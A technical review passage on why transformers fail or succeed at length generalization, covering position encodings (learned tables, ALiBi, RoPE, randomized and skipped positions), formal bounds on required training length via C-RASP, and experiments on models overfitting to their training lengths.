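### Position pinning

In a learned absolute position table, the row for any position beyond the longest training sequence is never used in training, so its gradient is exactly zero. The row keeps its random initial values or, under weight decay, shrinks toward zero. When a test sequence is more than K tokens longer than the longest training sequence, both the last token and the target have untrained rows, and nothing in those rows identifies the target.

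The trained head instead attends to a fixed position within the training range, which Singh's team calls position pinning. With K = 2 and positions counted from 0, the right position in the longest training sequences was 13. Under the strongest weight decay tested, the position the head attended to averaged 12.7 over three runs. Without weight decay, it averaged 7.3 and varied more. Stretching the trained table to cover longer sequences, reusing its last row or rescaling the position numbers left accuracy at chance.

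Han and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their simulations, some setting of the attention weights would also solve the longer task for 20 to 35 percent of random draws of the untrained vectors. Training can't single out that setting, because the untrained vectors don't affect the training error.

In a larger model, an average score can hide the sudden failure. Singh's team trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to shift a whole sequence by three places. With a learned position table, accuracy was 0.66 at length 24, 0.51 at 32 and 0.37 at 48. The model was still accurate at the first 16 positions and near chance at all later ones, so its average accuracy fell gradually, roughly in line with the share of trained positions. With rotary encodings, accuracy stayed at 1.00.

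Absolute encoding can generalize better than rotary encoding when the task is to attend to the first token of a sequence. Han's team also trained single-head models on this task, with lengths up to 20. The model with a learned position table was always right at length 60. The rotary model reached only 0.13 accuracy at length 30, because the distance to the first token grows with the sequence.

### ALiBi and learned distance biases

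ALiBi and T5's position encoding also depend only on distance, but they differ in which distances they can select. ALiBi penalizes distance, so it always gives nearer tokens more weight when content plays no role. In Singh's experiment, ALiBi scored about 0.97 with K = 1 but only 0.11 to 0.13 with K = 2, where it still selected the token one place back.

Even the result for K = 1 may be fragile. In Han's experiments, a single ALiBi head reached only 0.18 on copying the previous token at length 60, while a model with two layers and four heads reached 1.00. ALiBi's position bias favors the current token over the previous one, so the head must use content to lower the current token's score. The two training setups may differ in how readily a single head learns this.

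A T5-style encoding adds a learned number to each attention score based on distance, and all far distances share one number. It learned K = 2 as well as K = 1, but its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 at longer lengths. Each additional far token gets the shared number and takes the same share of attention, so attention is diluted faster than under RoPE.

Sharing learned numbers across distances also prevents a problem similar to the absolute table's. If each distance had its own number, only sequences longer than that distance could train it, so a length distribution skewed toward short sequences would leave the long distances undertrained.

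### The copying shortcut under a relative encoding

In Kawata's copying task, the answer is always ℓ + 1 tokens before the second trigger. With a relative encoding, the natural positional shortcut for ℓ = 3 is therefore to look 4 tokens back, rather than to link position 9 to position 5.

If every training sequence has the same ℓ, this shortcut is always right in training, and a rotary head would probably apply it at every length. An absolute link from position 9 has no effect in a sequence of 60 tokens, but "4 back" still picks a token. A relative encoding could therefore spread the error to lengths where the absolute model copies correctly.

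This is an inference, and no theorem covers the case. The theorems of Kawata and colleagues assume absolute positions. Han's theorem on relative heads covers only position, not competition between position and content.

When ℓ takes several values, the distance to the answer, ℓ + 1, varies. It equals half of T − 1, where T is the number of tokens, so it grows with the sequence. Han's theorem implies that a single relative head whose score has one highest peak can't follow this growing distance to ever longer sequences. The shortcut can fail even within the training data. The answer is 11 tokens back when ℓ = 10 and 12 back when ℓ = 11. Both distances exist in both kinds of sequence, and each distance gets the same score in both, so a head that uses only position makes the same choice for both and gets one wrong.

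Widely spaced lengths give no such evidence against the shortcut. With ℓ = 10 and ℓ = 40, a head that scores distance 41 highest and distance 11 second highest is always right in training, because the 23-token sequences at ℓ = 10 have no token 41 positions back. The spacing of the lengths may therefore matter under a relative encoding, but the max-sum ratio R does not account for it.

A rough version of the one-step calculation, with a learned score for each distance instead of position vectors, gives the same comparison between R and 1/K, where K is the number of triggers. In the earlier example with two triggers, and with half the sequences at ℓ = 10 and half at ℓ = 40, distance 11 gets a score of 0.78 and the trigger's link gets 0.50. The model would now fail on the 60-token test sequence, which the absolute model should copy correctly. It would also fail on the 83-token training sequences,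 where the answer gets 0.22 + 0.50 = 0.72. Further training would presumably correct the error on the training sequences and weaken the shortcut, so the one-step calculation predicts the final model even less well here than under absolute positions.

A relative encoding may also weaken the general rule. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that replacing absolute positions with RoPE markedly lowered accuracy on a task that relies on induction heads. The models had trouble learning to attend to the previous token, and the induction head was less clear. The effect was strongest when the training data had little variety, and enough variety made up for it. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the causal mask alone lets a transformer reconstruct absolute positions, so deeper models may recover the absolute shortcut even with a relative encoding.

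To copy a string exactly, a model has to look back by the length of the string plus a constant, so the distance grows with the string. Wen's team argues that RoPE represents such a distance poorly, so models match similar stretches of text instead. In their tests, published in July 2026, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often copied well under half of the longer repetitive strings correctly.

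One remedy, 2D-RoPE, numbers each token by line and by place within the line. When a string and its copy are on separate lines, matching tokens are always the same distance apart. One-layer models with this encoding copied strings perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length.

### Randomized positions

Another approach is to assign position numbers at random during training, so that short sequences also train high positions. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) drew n different numbers between 1 and 2,048 for each batch of n-token sequences, sorted them and used them in place of 1 to n. A five-token sequence might have the positions 88, 301, 742, 1,190 and 2,003. This preserves the order of the tokens but not the exact distances between them.

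Training lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 40, so an average batch used about 20 of the 2,048 position numbers. Each number, high or low, therefore came up in about 1 percent of training steps.

Ruoss's team tested the method on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, at lengths from 41 to 500. Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points on average, but the gains were uneven:

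| Task (guessing gives 50%) | Encoding | Standard positions | Randomized positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | Learned absolute | 50.7% | 97.5% |
| Even pairs | RoPE | 51.0% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | Learned absolute | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| Reverse a string | Relative (Transformer-XL) | 58.3% | 95.1% |
| Duplicate a string | Relative (Transformer-XL) | 51.7% | 75.1% |
| Binary multiplication | Relative (Transformer-XL) | 52.2% | 50.1% |

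Training every row of a learned position table was enough for some tasks but barely helped with reversing a string, so undertrained positions explain only part of length generalization failure. Each entry in the results table is the best of 30 runs (ten random starts at each of three learning rates), so a typical run would do worse.

Training with randomized positions takes little compute because the training sequences stay short. On one task, a model trained this way on lengths up to 40 passed 90 percent accuracy about 35 times faster than a model trained on lengths up to 500. However, the developer has to know the longest test length in advance. If the range of position numbers is far larger than the length of the training sequences, each number comes up too rarely in training.

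Randomized positions might also weaken the shortcut in the copying task. The middle token of a nine-token sequence would have a different position number in each batch, which would spread the positional link over many pairs of numbers, as more varied lengths do. But the distance to the previous token would also vary, and an ordinary induction head has to find that token first. It isn't clear whether randomized positions would weaken the shortcut or the induction head more.

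### Skipped positions

Positional skip-wise training (PoSE) cuts each training sequence into chunks, numbers the tokens consecutively within each chunk, and leaves a random gap in the numbering between chunks. In the two-chunk version used by Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, a 50-token sequence might have its first 30 tokens numbered 121 to 150 and the other 20 numbered 403 to 422. Training thus covers high position numbers and, unlike random padding, long distances between tokens. Most short distances are unchanged. Adjacent tokens stay one number apart except at the cut, so a head can still learn to find the previous token. At test time, tokens are numbered consecutively throughout the sequence.

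Golowich et al. combined PoSE with RoPE on a task called sparse parity. The input alternates between symbols and bits, and a few of the symbols are special. The model has to predict whether the bits right after the special symbols contain an odd or even number of 1s. After training on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens with up to eight special symbols, the model was nearly perfect on sequences of up to 500 tokens.

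Models trained with up to 10 or 12 special symbols were also nearly perfect at the training lengths, but they did worse on longer sequences as the number of special symbols rose. To explain this, the researchers propose that length generalization works when each prediction depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens. They prove a version of this for an idealized form of attention, assuming the relevant tokens are close together. They conjecture that PoSE removes the need for them to be close.

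The researchers also tried PoSE on ordinary text, training a model on 64-token sequences from C4 and testing it on 128 tokens. Using PoSE from the start worked poorly, so they switched it on only for the last 30 percent of training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next tokens higher probability:

| Training length | Perplexity at 64 tokens | Perplexity at 128 tokens |
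|---|---|---|
| 64, with PoSE at the end | 17.59 | 14.74 |
| 128, without PoSE | 17.62 | 14.49 |

The model trained on short sequences came close to the one trained at full length. Its improvement from 64 to 128 tokens overstates what it gained from distant text, because longer sequences have a smaller share of predictions made with very little context. A test on the last token alone gives better evidence of that gain. Adding the five most influential earlier tokens to the most recent 64 helped about as much as showing the model the whole text. However, the test covers only a doubling of a very short length.

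PoSE did much worse on a task in which the model follows a chain of variable assignments and writes down the intermediate steps. Results were better with a method that gives matching tokens the same position number and trains the model to predict those numbers itself. That model generalized well up to three times its training length.

Renumbering positions doesn't change the number of tokens in the softmax. A 50-token sequence with positions up to 500 still has only 50 terms, so training never requires the relevant token to outscore the others by the margin it would need among 500. Ruoss et al. identify the weakening of attention on longer sequences as a separate cause of failure that their method does not address.

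## How long the longest training sequences must be

The max-sum ratio R depends on how often each length occurs in training. Another line of research addresses the simpler question of how long the longest training sequences must be to guarantee that a model that gets them all right is also right on longer ones.

Experiments on arithmetic suggested that such a length exists. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, by Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, cites a 2021 experiment by Nogueira's team, whose models couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, whether they had 50 million parameters or 3 billion. Models trained on 30 digits could add 60-digit numbers, and beyond a certain amount of training data, adding more barely helped. In *Position Coupling* (2024), Cho, Cha and colleagues similarly found that training on longer numbers let one-layer models add longer numbers.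 These models gave digits with the same place value the same position number, and training on up to 160 digits was enough for them to add 500-digit numbers.

Very few long examples may be enough. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi et al., 2023) found that models with relative encodings could add 15-digit numbers after training on 5-digit ones, but that multiplication didn't generalize this way. Adding 10 to 50 long sequences to the training set, which the paper calls priming, let models trained on 5-digit by 3-digit products multiply 35-digit by 3-digit numbers. The number of long sequences needed grew only logarithmically with the size of the training set, so their share could be tiny. A tail this thin would hardly change R. Priming still gives the model a few examples of the longer length, so it doesn't show that a model can generalize to a length it has never seen.

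### Rules that agree on short sequences

Suppose one rule accepts strings of a's and b's with at least five a's, and another accepts those with at least six. Both reject every string of up to four tokens, so no amount of training on such strings can favor either rule. The shortest string they disagree on is "aaaaa".

Length complexity generalizes this example to a class of rules whose descriptions have at most a given size, such as all programs of up to 100 symbols. It is the smallest length n such that any two different rules in the class disagree on some string of at most n tokens. If the correct rule and the model are both in the class, a model that is right on every string of up to n tokens must be right on strings of every length. Without the size limit, there might be no such n, because the class could contain rules that differ from the correct one only on arbitrarily long strings.

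*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies when it is possible to compute how long the longest training sequences must be. It proves bounds for some simple classes of programs written in C-RASP, a language that most other results on this question also rely on.

### A guarantee with an unknown threshold

A C-RASP program computes true-or-false values and counts at each position of a sequence. Its main operation counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition. The program can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results of comparisons with "and" and "not". To check whether parentheses balance, for example, it counts the opening and closing ones up to each position. It accepts the string if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the two totals are equal at the end.

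A transformer can compare two counts with an attention head that gives all earlier tokens the same score. The head returns the fraction of tokens that satisfy a condition, and comparing two such fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts.

Huang, Yang and colleagues extended the language in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) so that a program can also look back a fixed distance or count only every second or third position. They proved that an idealized training procedure generalizes to longer sequences on every task that has such a program. For a context window of n tokens, the procedure picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens and has close to the lowest possible complexity penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes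 a term for attention links, to discourage accidental links between positions too far apart to occur together in training.

According to the theorem, once the window size is large enough, every transformer picked in this way is correct on all inputs up to length n. The penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes an error at some length, so once the training data include all of those lengths, only correct algorithms remain. The proof doesn't establish how long the training sequences must be for this to happen.

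Some tasks have no such program. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any rule in their class, the amount of information the model needs from the first half of a string to process the second half grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Copying an arbitrary string of 1,000 zeros and ones requires all 1,000 bits, so copying arbitrary binary strings isn't in the class, and neither is adding numbers of arbitrary length. Copying a string in which no symbol repeats is in the class, since an induction head can do it. This matches the trouble that Wen's team found with repetitive strings. A transformer can still copy arbitrary strings up to some length, but Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues explain in *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) that the model or its weights must then grow with that length. If training favors simple solutions, it will tend to find one that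 works only for the trained lengths.

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They studied 17 formal languages (tasks that ask which symbols may come next in a string), finding a program for 13 and proving that none exists for the other four. Models generalized only on the 13 with a program. However, the longest test inputs were only three times the maximum training length. The researchers chose the training settings by performance on lengths up to 100, so only the results from 101 to 150 are a clean test.

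### Bounds for one and two layers

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) calculate how long the training sequences must be for transformers with one or two layers. They use the same kind of idealized model, extended to sequences of any length, and compare a trained model f with the correct model g.

The argument replaces a long sequence with a short one. If a one-layer model attends equally to all tokens of certain kinds, its output depends only on their proportions, so a 1,000-token sequence with 300 a's and 700 b's has the same effect as one with 3 a's and 7 b's. Suppose two models f and g agree on short sequences, and every long sequence x has a short stand-in z that works for both. Then f(x) ≈ f(z) ≈ g(z) ≈ g(x). The training sequences therefore have to be long enough to include a good stand-in for every longer sequence.

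For one layer, a sufficient length is on the order of the larger of two terms:

2^(p/γ) and L² Δ⁷ S⁶ τ² / ε²

In the second term, ε is the permitted error, S the vocabulary size, L a measure of the size of the weights, Δ the number of tokens after which position vectors repeat, and τ the farthest distance at which relative position matters. Halving ε quadruples this length, and doubling S multiplies it by 64. These are upper bounds, and the length actually needed may be much shorter.

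The first term is the length at which attention becomes all-or-nothing. The model multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the sequence length n, so a token whose score is γ below the highest gets n^(−γ) times the top token's weight. With p bits of precision, its weight rounds to zero once n reaches 2^(p/γ). For p = 8, that is 256 tokens if γ is 1, but 65,536 if γ is 0.5. Izzo and colleagues suspect that attention can become all-or-nothing at much shorter lengths.

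The two-layer bound grows exponentially with the size of the weights in the first layer. It covers a generalized induction task, in which the model finds all earlier occurrences of the last k tokens and predicts the next token from the tokens that followed them. A rough calculation gives a sufficient training length of 1/ε raised to a power proportional to k².

In experiments with small transformers trained on three artificial tasks, the error grew with sequence length and then levelled off. The plateau was lower after training on longer sequences and higher on harder tasks, such as those with a larger k or vocabulary. The theory predicts both trends but not the plateau's actual height, so a developer couldn't use it to choose a training length.

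### The condition on the data

These guarantees assume that the model is nearly right on every sequence up to the required length, but a developer normally knows only the average error on sequences drawn from some distribution. To get a guarantee from average error, Izzo and colleagues assume that short and long sequences resemble each other. In their theorem, sequences of every length are generated by the same process, which picks random token frequencies for each sequence and then draws its tokens independently.

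Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose sequences of up to a million tokens use one half of the vocabulary and longer ones use the other half. A model trained only on the shorter sequences learns nothing about the tokens in the longer ones. Since the switch could happen at any length, no finite training length is always enough. The same problem arises if the second half of the vocabulary does appear in short sequences, but very rarely.

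Ordinary training text probably doesn't fully meet this condition. Its longest documents are books and transcripts, while most short ones are web pages, so the content changes with length. A model that performs well on web pages of 2,000 tokens may have learned too little about how a long novel works, even if its attention handles long distances well.

The theorem also requires a small average error at each length separately, not just over the whole training distribution. With a skewed distribution, a model can have a small average error overall and still fail on all the rare long sequences.

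### No computable bound in general

Chen's team left open whether similar bounds exist for all C-RASP programs. Yang's team proved that they don't, even for programs of depth two, which correspond to two-layer transformers. A sufficient training length exists for each program size, because there are only finitely many pairs of programs to tell apart. But no algorithm can compute such a length for every size, so the required length grows faster than any computable function.

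The proof connects training lengths to equations in whole numbers:

1. Suppose someone had a formula that gives a sufficient length for each program size.
2. They could then find out whether a program accepts any string at all. They would run it on every string up to that length and check whether it ever differs from a program that rejects everything.
3. For any equation, there is a program that accepts only strings that encode a solution.
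4. The formula would therefore make it possible to decide whether any given equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known for decades that no algorithm can do this, which settled a problem posed by David Hilbert.

Step 3 is surprising because C-RASP can't multiply, but it can check a multiplication written out as a string. The string for 2 × 3 = 6 is "xx" followed by three copies of "zzyZZY", 20 symbols in all. It has two x's, three y's and six lower-case z's. The capital letters help the program check that all blocks have the same size. It does this by counting. At each y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at each Y the numbers of z's and Z's so far must be equal.

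The earlier bounds still hold because they cover narrower classes. Chen's two-layer programs can't compare a difference of counts with a fixed number, as in "at most four more a's than b's". The theorem by Izzo and colleagues covers transformers whose output changes smoothly, while a program's answer jumps from false to true when a count changes by one. The theorem also allows small errors.

Computers work with limited precision, and a transformer that rounds all its numbers, including those inside attention, can count only up to some limit. For such models, Yang's team proved that a sufficient training length is computable and at most exponential in the size of the model, and that no general bound can be much better. For example, a rule that accepts only strings with at least 2²⁰ a's has a very short description, but only strings of at least 1,048,576 tokens can distinguish it from a rule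 that rejects everything. Simple tasks may need far shorter sequences.

Yang's team considers the most favorable case, in which the learner sees every string up to the chosen length and fits them all perfectly. In practice, training sets contain only a small fraction of the possible strings, so the number of training strings also matters.

### Length and sample size together

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn treat both requirements at once in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026), for transformers with any number of layers, fixed-precision numbers and no position encoding. The "teacher" is a transformer that computes the correct rule, and the "student" is the model that must learn it.

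Because of the rounding, a model of this kind can detect that a string contains an a, or at least five a's, but beyond some limit more a's change nothing. As it reads a string, its record of what came before can therefore change only a limited number of times and never returns to an earlier state. The researchers combine the records of teacher and student into one machine, with a special state for when the two have disagreed. The machine's height is the length of its longest possible chain of changes, and the threshold C is an upper bound on the height.

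If teacher and student agree on all strings of up to C tokens, they agree on every string. Given a longer string on which they disagree, we could delete every token that left the machine's state unchanged. At most C tokens would remain, and they would take the machine through the same states, so the models would disagree on the shorter string too.

Henry and colleagues give two formulas for C and use whichever is smaller. One grows linearly with the number of layers and exponentially with the number of dimensions per head. The other does not depend on the model's width but grows very fast with the number of symbols. Neither gives a usable number for a real model. With 256 possible values per number and 16 dimensions per head, the first formula contains the factor 256¹⁷, or about 10⁴¹. They say they aim to predict trends, not specific lengths.

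Training strings come from a uniform distribution over all strings up to a maximum length n. Suppose there are s different symbols. Unless the machine has reached a final state, which it can never leave, at least one of the s symbols changes its state. Each random token therefore moves it forward with a probability of at least 1/s. After C moves it must be in a final state, and the string then shows how teacher and student compare on everything that could follow. The useful fraction, the probability that a string of length n gets this far, is at least

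a(n) = probability of at least C successes in n independent trials, each with probability 1/s

The main theorem states that, with high probability, the student's error at every length of n or more is at most

s/(s − 1) × B / (number of samples × a(n))

B grows with the sizes of the two models and with the required confidence. The denominator is the expected number of useful samples, so a larger fraction of useful samples makes up for having fewer samples overall.

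### An example with two symbols

With two symbols and C = 5, each token has at least an even chance of moving the machine forward. A five-token string is useful only if all five tokens do so, which has a probability of 1/32. With ten tokens, the probability that at least five do so is 638/1,024, or 0.62. Ten-token strings therefore reach the same error bound with about a twentieth as many samples and, since each string is twice as long, about a tenth as many tokens.

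| Maximum length | Useful fraction | Samples for 1,000 useful ones | Tokens in those samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | No number is enough | – |
| 5 | 0.03 | 32,000 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 9,100 | 55,000 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 2,800 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 1,240 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1,006 | 20,000 |

The token counts assume that every string has the maximum length. Just above the threshold, one more token per string cuts the number of samples needed to less than a third. Beyond 12 tokens per string, extra length increases the total token count. If computation grows with the square of the length, as in ordinary attention, a length of 10 requires the least computation.

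Henry and colleagues also give a formula for a good training length under a fixed token budget. For this example it gives 22 tokens, which takes about 1.5 times as many tokens as the optimum. The formula becomes more accurate as C grows, and it mainly implies that the length should be roughly s × C, not just above C. A separate lower bound proves that short strings are this wasteful for at least certain tasks and distributions, where the expected error also falls only in proportion to the number of useful samples. The upper bound on the error doesn't prove this.

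### Why a high max-sum ratio does no harm here

A uniform distribution over strings favors long strings. With two symbols, each extra token doubles the number of possible strings, so about half of all strings up to length n have exactly n tokens and a quarter have n − 1. R is 0.43 for n = 10 and approaches 0.5 for longer strings. With 20 symbols, 95 percent of the strings have the maximum length, and R is close to 0.95. Under the simple comparison for the copying task, such a distribution supports only one trigger, but the theorem guarantees generalization for any number of symbols if there are enough strings and they are long enough.

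The training data in the two theories differ in more than length. In the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, the content rule and the positional rule agree on every training sequence, so no training length is enough to tell them apart. In the other theory, uniform sampling gives every layout up to length n some probability. A student with a wrong rule will therefore make errors on some strings of length up to n, and a larger training set is more likely to include one of them.

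The models differ too. Kawata's transformer can store links between absolute positions, such as from 9 to 5. Each link weakens as the training data spread over more lengths, which is why R matters there. Henry's transformers have no position encoding, so they can't store such links. They can still compute some positions from the causal mask, as the paper's constructions show, but a rule that uses those positions counts toward C like any other rule.

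The theorems differ most in how they treat learning. Kawata's theorem follows the weights through one gradient step per matrix, and the model learns the rule with the stronger signal even though both rules fit. Henry's theorem assumes that the student already fits the training set perfectly and doesn't model how it got there. It covers two idealized learners, one that may return any student that fits and one that draws weights at random until it finds a fit, which favors rules that many weight settings produce. With either learner, two rules don't compete for strength during training, so the frequency of a length matters only through the number of useful samples.

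The two results are therefore compatible. R matters when the data fit more than one rule and training determines which one the model learns. The threshold C matters when sequences above a certain length are needed to determine the rule. The results therefore imply different ways to choose data for training with little compute. Proposition 8 uses only the shortest lengths, in rising proportion, while Henry's bound supports using strings well above the threshold. The bound doesn't require the skew toward the maximum length, and the theorem also has a version for training lengths drawn uniformly.

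### Experiments on three task families

Henry and colleagues tested the predicted trends on ordinary transformers with 32-bit numbers, trained with the Adam optimizer. Each task family has a difficulty setting k:

| Family | What the model must detect | Values of k |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | Whether the string has had at least k blocks of a's and b's | 4 to 7 |
| Alphabet | Whether all k symbols have occurred | 10, 12, 15, 20 |
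| Induction | Which symbols have followed the current one so far | 5 to 8 symbols |

In the alphabet task, a positive example must contain all 15 symbols. When symbols are drawn uniformly, a 15-token string contains all of them about three times in a million, and a 50-token string does about 60 percent of the time. A model trained on random 15-token strings would therefore almost never see a positive example.

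The induction task needs information about neighboring tokens, which the basic theory lacks, so an extended version adds attention heads that see only a short window of recent tokens. The theory still applies, but its numbers get worse. With a window of one token and two layers, the bound on the threshold triples, and with two symbols the minimum chance that a token moves the machine forward drops from 1/2 to 1/8.

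In all three families, harder tasks needed longer strings and more samples. In experiments that varied length and sample size together and tested on strings five times the training length, longer training strings greatly reduced the number of samples needed. The benefit was nonlinear, as the formula predicts. For a fixed total number of tokens, a few long strings could work better than many short ones.

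Student size had little effect, although the bounds suggest that a larger student needs more data and longer strings. The theory thus overestimates what large models need, as worst-case bounds often do. The researchers ran each setting with 10 random seeds but kept only the runs that reached perfect training accuracy, to match the theorem's assumption. The experiments therefore leave out how often training falls short of a perfect fit, which may matter just as much in practice.

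### Testing theories against trained models

Several theories predict which tasks transformers can solve at all lengths, and they often disagree. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven of them on 19 tasks, including majority votes, arithmetic, nested parentheses and retrieval. The seven include C-RASP and three theories that describe attention that selects one or a few tokens. The rest come from the study of circuits, parallel computers and how sensitive functions are to small changes in their input.

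The study trained transformers on problems of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. It combined three model sizes with nine ways of handling position and trained each of the 27 configurations with five random seeds. A task counted as solved if at least one of these 135 models had a chance-adjusted accuracy above 90 percent at every test size. This standard is generous, so a failure is stronger evidence than a success.

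C-RASP predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes correctly, and the next best theory predicted 10. Its three errors were in both directions:

| Task | C-RASP prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Induction (one step) | Hard | Solved in 5 of 27 configurations |
| Parentheses of one type, limited nesting | Easy | Not solved |
| Parentheses of two types, limited nesting | Easy | Not solved |

Altabaa and colleagues attribute the error on induction to C-RASP weighing all earlier tokens equally, whereas real attention can pick out tokens that match the current one. They prove that some retrieval tasks need a C-RASP program of exponential size even though a single small attention head can do them. The error may also come partly from their use of plain C-RASP, in which a token can't look up its immediate predecessor. Huang's team added that ability and found programs for versions of the induction task.

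Theories in which attention selects single tokens predicted that transformers would fail on the majority task, but transformers learned to find the more common symbol and did so at longer lengths too. These theories don't account for ordinary attention's ability to average over the whole input.

C-RASP correctly classifies parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even) as hard, but the models in a separate experiment with fixed training sizes failed for a different reason than the theory gives. They did not fit even their training data. With 65,536 training examples of eight bits each, training accuracy was between 49.7 and 59.1 percent, although eight bits allow only 256 different inputs. The obstacle was therefore optimization, which none of the bounds on training length address, since they all assume that the model fits its training data.

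Relative position encodings worked best for one-step induction, sine and cosine encodings for looking up an item by its index, and no position encoding for parentheses with unlimited nesting. On the parentheses task, only one seed in one configuration succeeded. None of the seven theories predicts which encoding will lead training to a general rule.

The result on limited nesting conflicts with experiments cited by Henry and colleagues, in which transformers did generalize on such languages. Altabaa's team trained only on problems of size 8 to 32, so their models may have failed partly because those problems were too small. Repeating the test with several maximum training sizes would show whether the tasks that C-RASP classifies as easy just need larger training problems.

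## Models that overfit to their training lengths

The bounds on training length don't account for how a model came to fit its data, but experiments show that the training run also affects length generalization. A model with length-based overfitting does well on new sequences of the lengths it trained on but fails on longer ones and sometimes on shorter ones. Ordinary validation doesn't reveal the problem because it tests only the training lengths.

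### Outputs that match the training lengths

Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, trained one-layer transformers to edit strings made from two symbols. An encoder read the input, and a decoder wrote the output one token at a time until it produced an end marker. The researchers trained a separate model for each operation, using 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 symbols. They tested the models on new strings in three length ranges and counted an answer only if the whole output was correct.

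| Operation | 0–10 symbols | 11–15 (trained) | 16–20 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a symbol at the end | 59.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the first symbol | 52.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a symbol at the start | 41.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the last symbol | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse | 0% | 84.4% | 0% |

The failures on short strings happened at lengths close to the trained range. Only 255 binary strings have fewer than eight symbols, and the dataset had no duplicates, so at least 745 of the 1,000 short test strings were eight to ten symbols long.

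Variš and Bojar trained a separate English-to-Czech translation model on each of eight ranges of output length, from 1–10 tokens to 71–80. In each test range, the two best models were the one trained on that range and one trained on the full corpus. Quality, measured by overlap with a reference translation, fell as the test sentences became longer or shorter than the training sentences.

The main reason was the length of the outputs. The model trained on sentences of 71–80 tokens wrote translations up to ten times too long when the correct translation had at most ten tokens. In one example, the source sentence reports that a company doesn't collect its mail and closed its headquarters in Žižkov, a district of Prague, more than six years ago. The model trained on the shortest sentences left out the district and the date. The model trained on sentences of 51–60 tokens translated the sentence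 twice in a row, with errors.

Training data also fell from 30.9 million sentence pairs for the shortest length range to 0.4 million for the longest. Variš and Bojar note that this may have lowered the quality of the models trained on the longest sentences. A small corpus alone seems less likely to explain outputs that were ten times too long.

Another of their experiments separates sequence length from dependency distance by joining short sentence pairs into training examples of 51–60 tokens. When the joined sentences had 11–20 or 21–30 tokens each, the models translated long sentences about as well as a model trained on genuinely long ones. When they had at most ten tokens each, quality dropped on test sentences of more than 40 tokens, possibly because the model had never learned a dependency longer than ten tokens. In this task, sequence length seems to have mattered more than dependency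 distance, as long as the training sentences weren't extremely short.

Variš and Bojar took a model trained on the full corpus, which covered all lengths, and trained it for 30 more epochs (passes through the data) on one range of input lengths. The model got worse at the other lengths, and its performance dropped more on sentences above that range than below it.

### Correct answers that stop too early

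A model can score 0 percent while doing most of the task correctly, so Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, examined the wrong answers. They trained transformers with one layer and one attention head on strings of a's and b's, with lengths spread evenly over 21–30 or 31–40. The tasks were copying a string, flipping it (swapping a's and b's) and reversing it.

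Models trained only on copying or only on flipping made few or no errors on shorter strings. Models trained to reverse strings always failed on shorter ones, perhaps because one layer is too few for a general solution. Every model failed as soon as strings exceeded the maximum training length, but when copying or flipping, the model usually wrote a correct beginning and then stopped too soon. It had learned which symbol to write next, but where it stopped depended on the lengths it was trained on.

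The end marker wasn't the only cause. In a second version of the tasks, the researchers padded every output to 70 symbols, with a c to mark the end of the copy and d's to fill the rest, so the end marker always came at the same place. The models still cut long copies short, this time by switching to the padding too early.

The padded version also contains a conflict similar to the one in Kawata's copying task. The training strings had 31–40 symbols and were padded to a total of 70, so the padding always had 30–39 symbols. A 10-symbol string needs 60 symbols of padding, far more than any training example had. If the model adds only 39, the most it saw in training, its output ends at 49 symbols. The models often stopped before 70, and they did so more often as training went on.

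In the same runs, longer training improved the copying itself. The ability to copy shorter strings mostly appeared after accuracy at the training lengths had levelled off. The 2021 models trained for 100 epochs and the 2024 models for up to 400, which may be why the 2021 models did worse on short strings. The comparison is loose because the two studies also used different string lengths and numbers of attention heads.

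### Longer training, worse results on long inputs

Training duration has a clearer effect in language models. Vasylenko and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models on 40 billion tokens, always in sequences of 2,048 tokens (2K). Some of the attention used ALiBi and the rest used no position encoding. In earlier research, this combination had worked well beyond the training length. Each run took about 80,000 steps, with roughly 250 sequences per step.

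The researchers tested the models at several points during training on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic tasks that require finding or combining information in a long input. At 4K to 8K tokens, two to four times the training length, the score of the model with weight decay peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps, before the halfway point of the run, and then fell. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55 percent higher, but by the end of training the score had dropped to almost half of its maximum.

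Each curve shows the best of three random starts for its setting, chosen by RULER score at the same long lengths. This selection makes every setting look better, so the 55 percent difference may not be typical. Without weight decay, the three runs overfit more on average than the best one did. The decline is more convincing than the exact peaks because it appeared even in the runs chosen for doing well.

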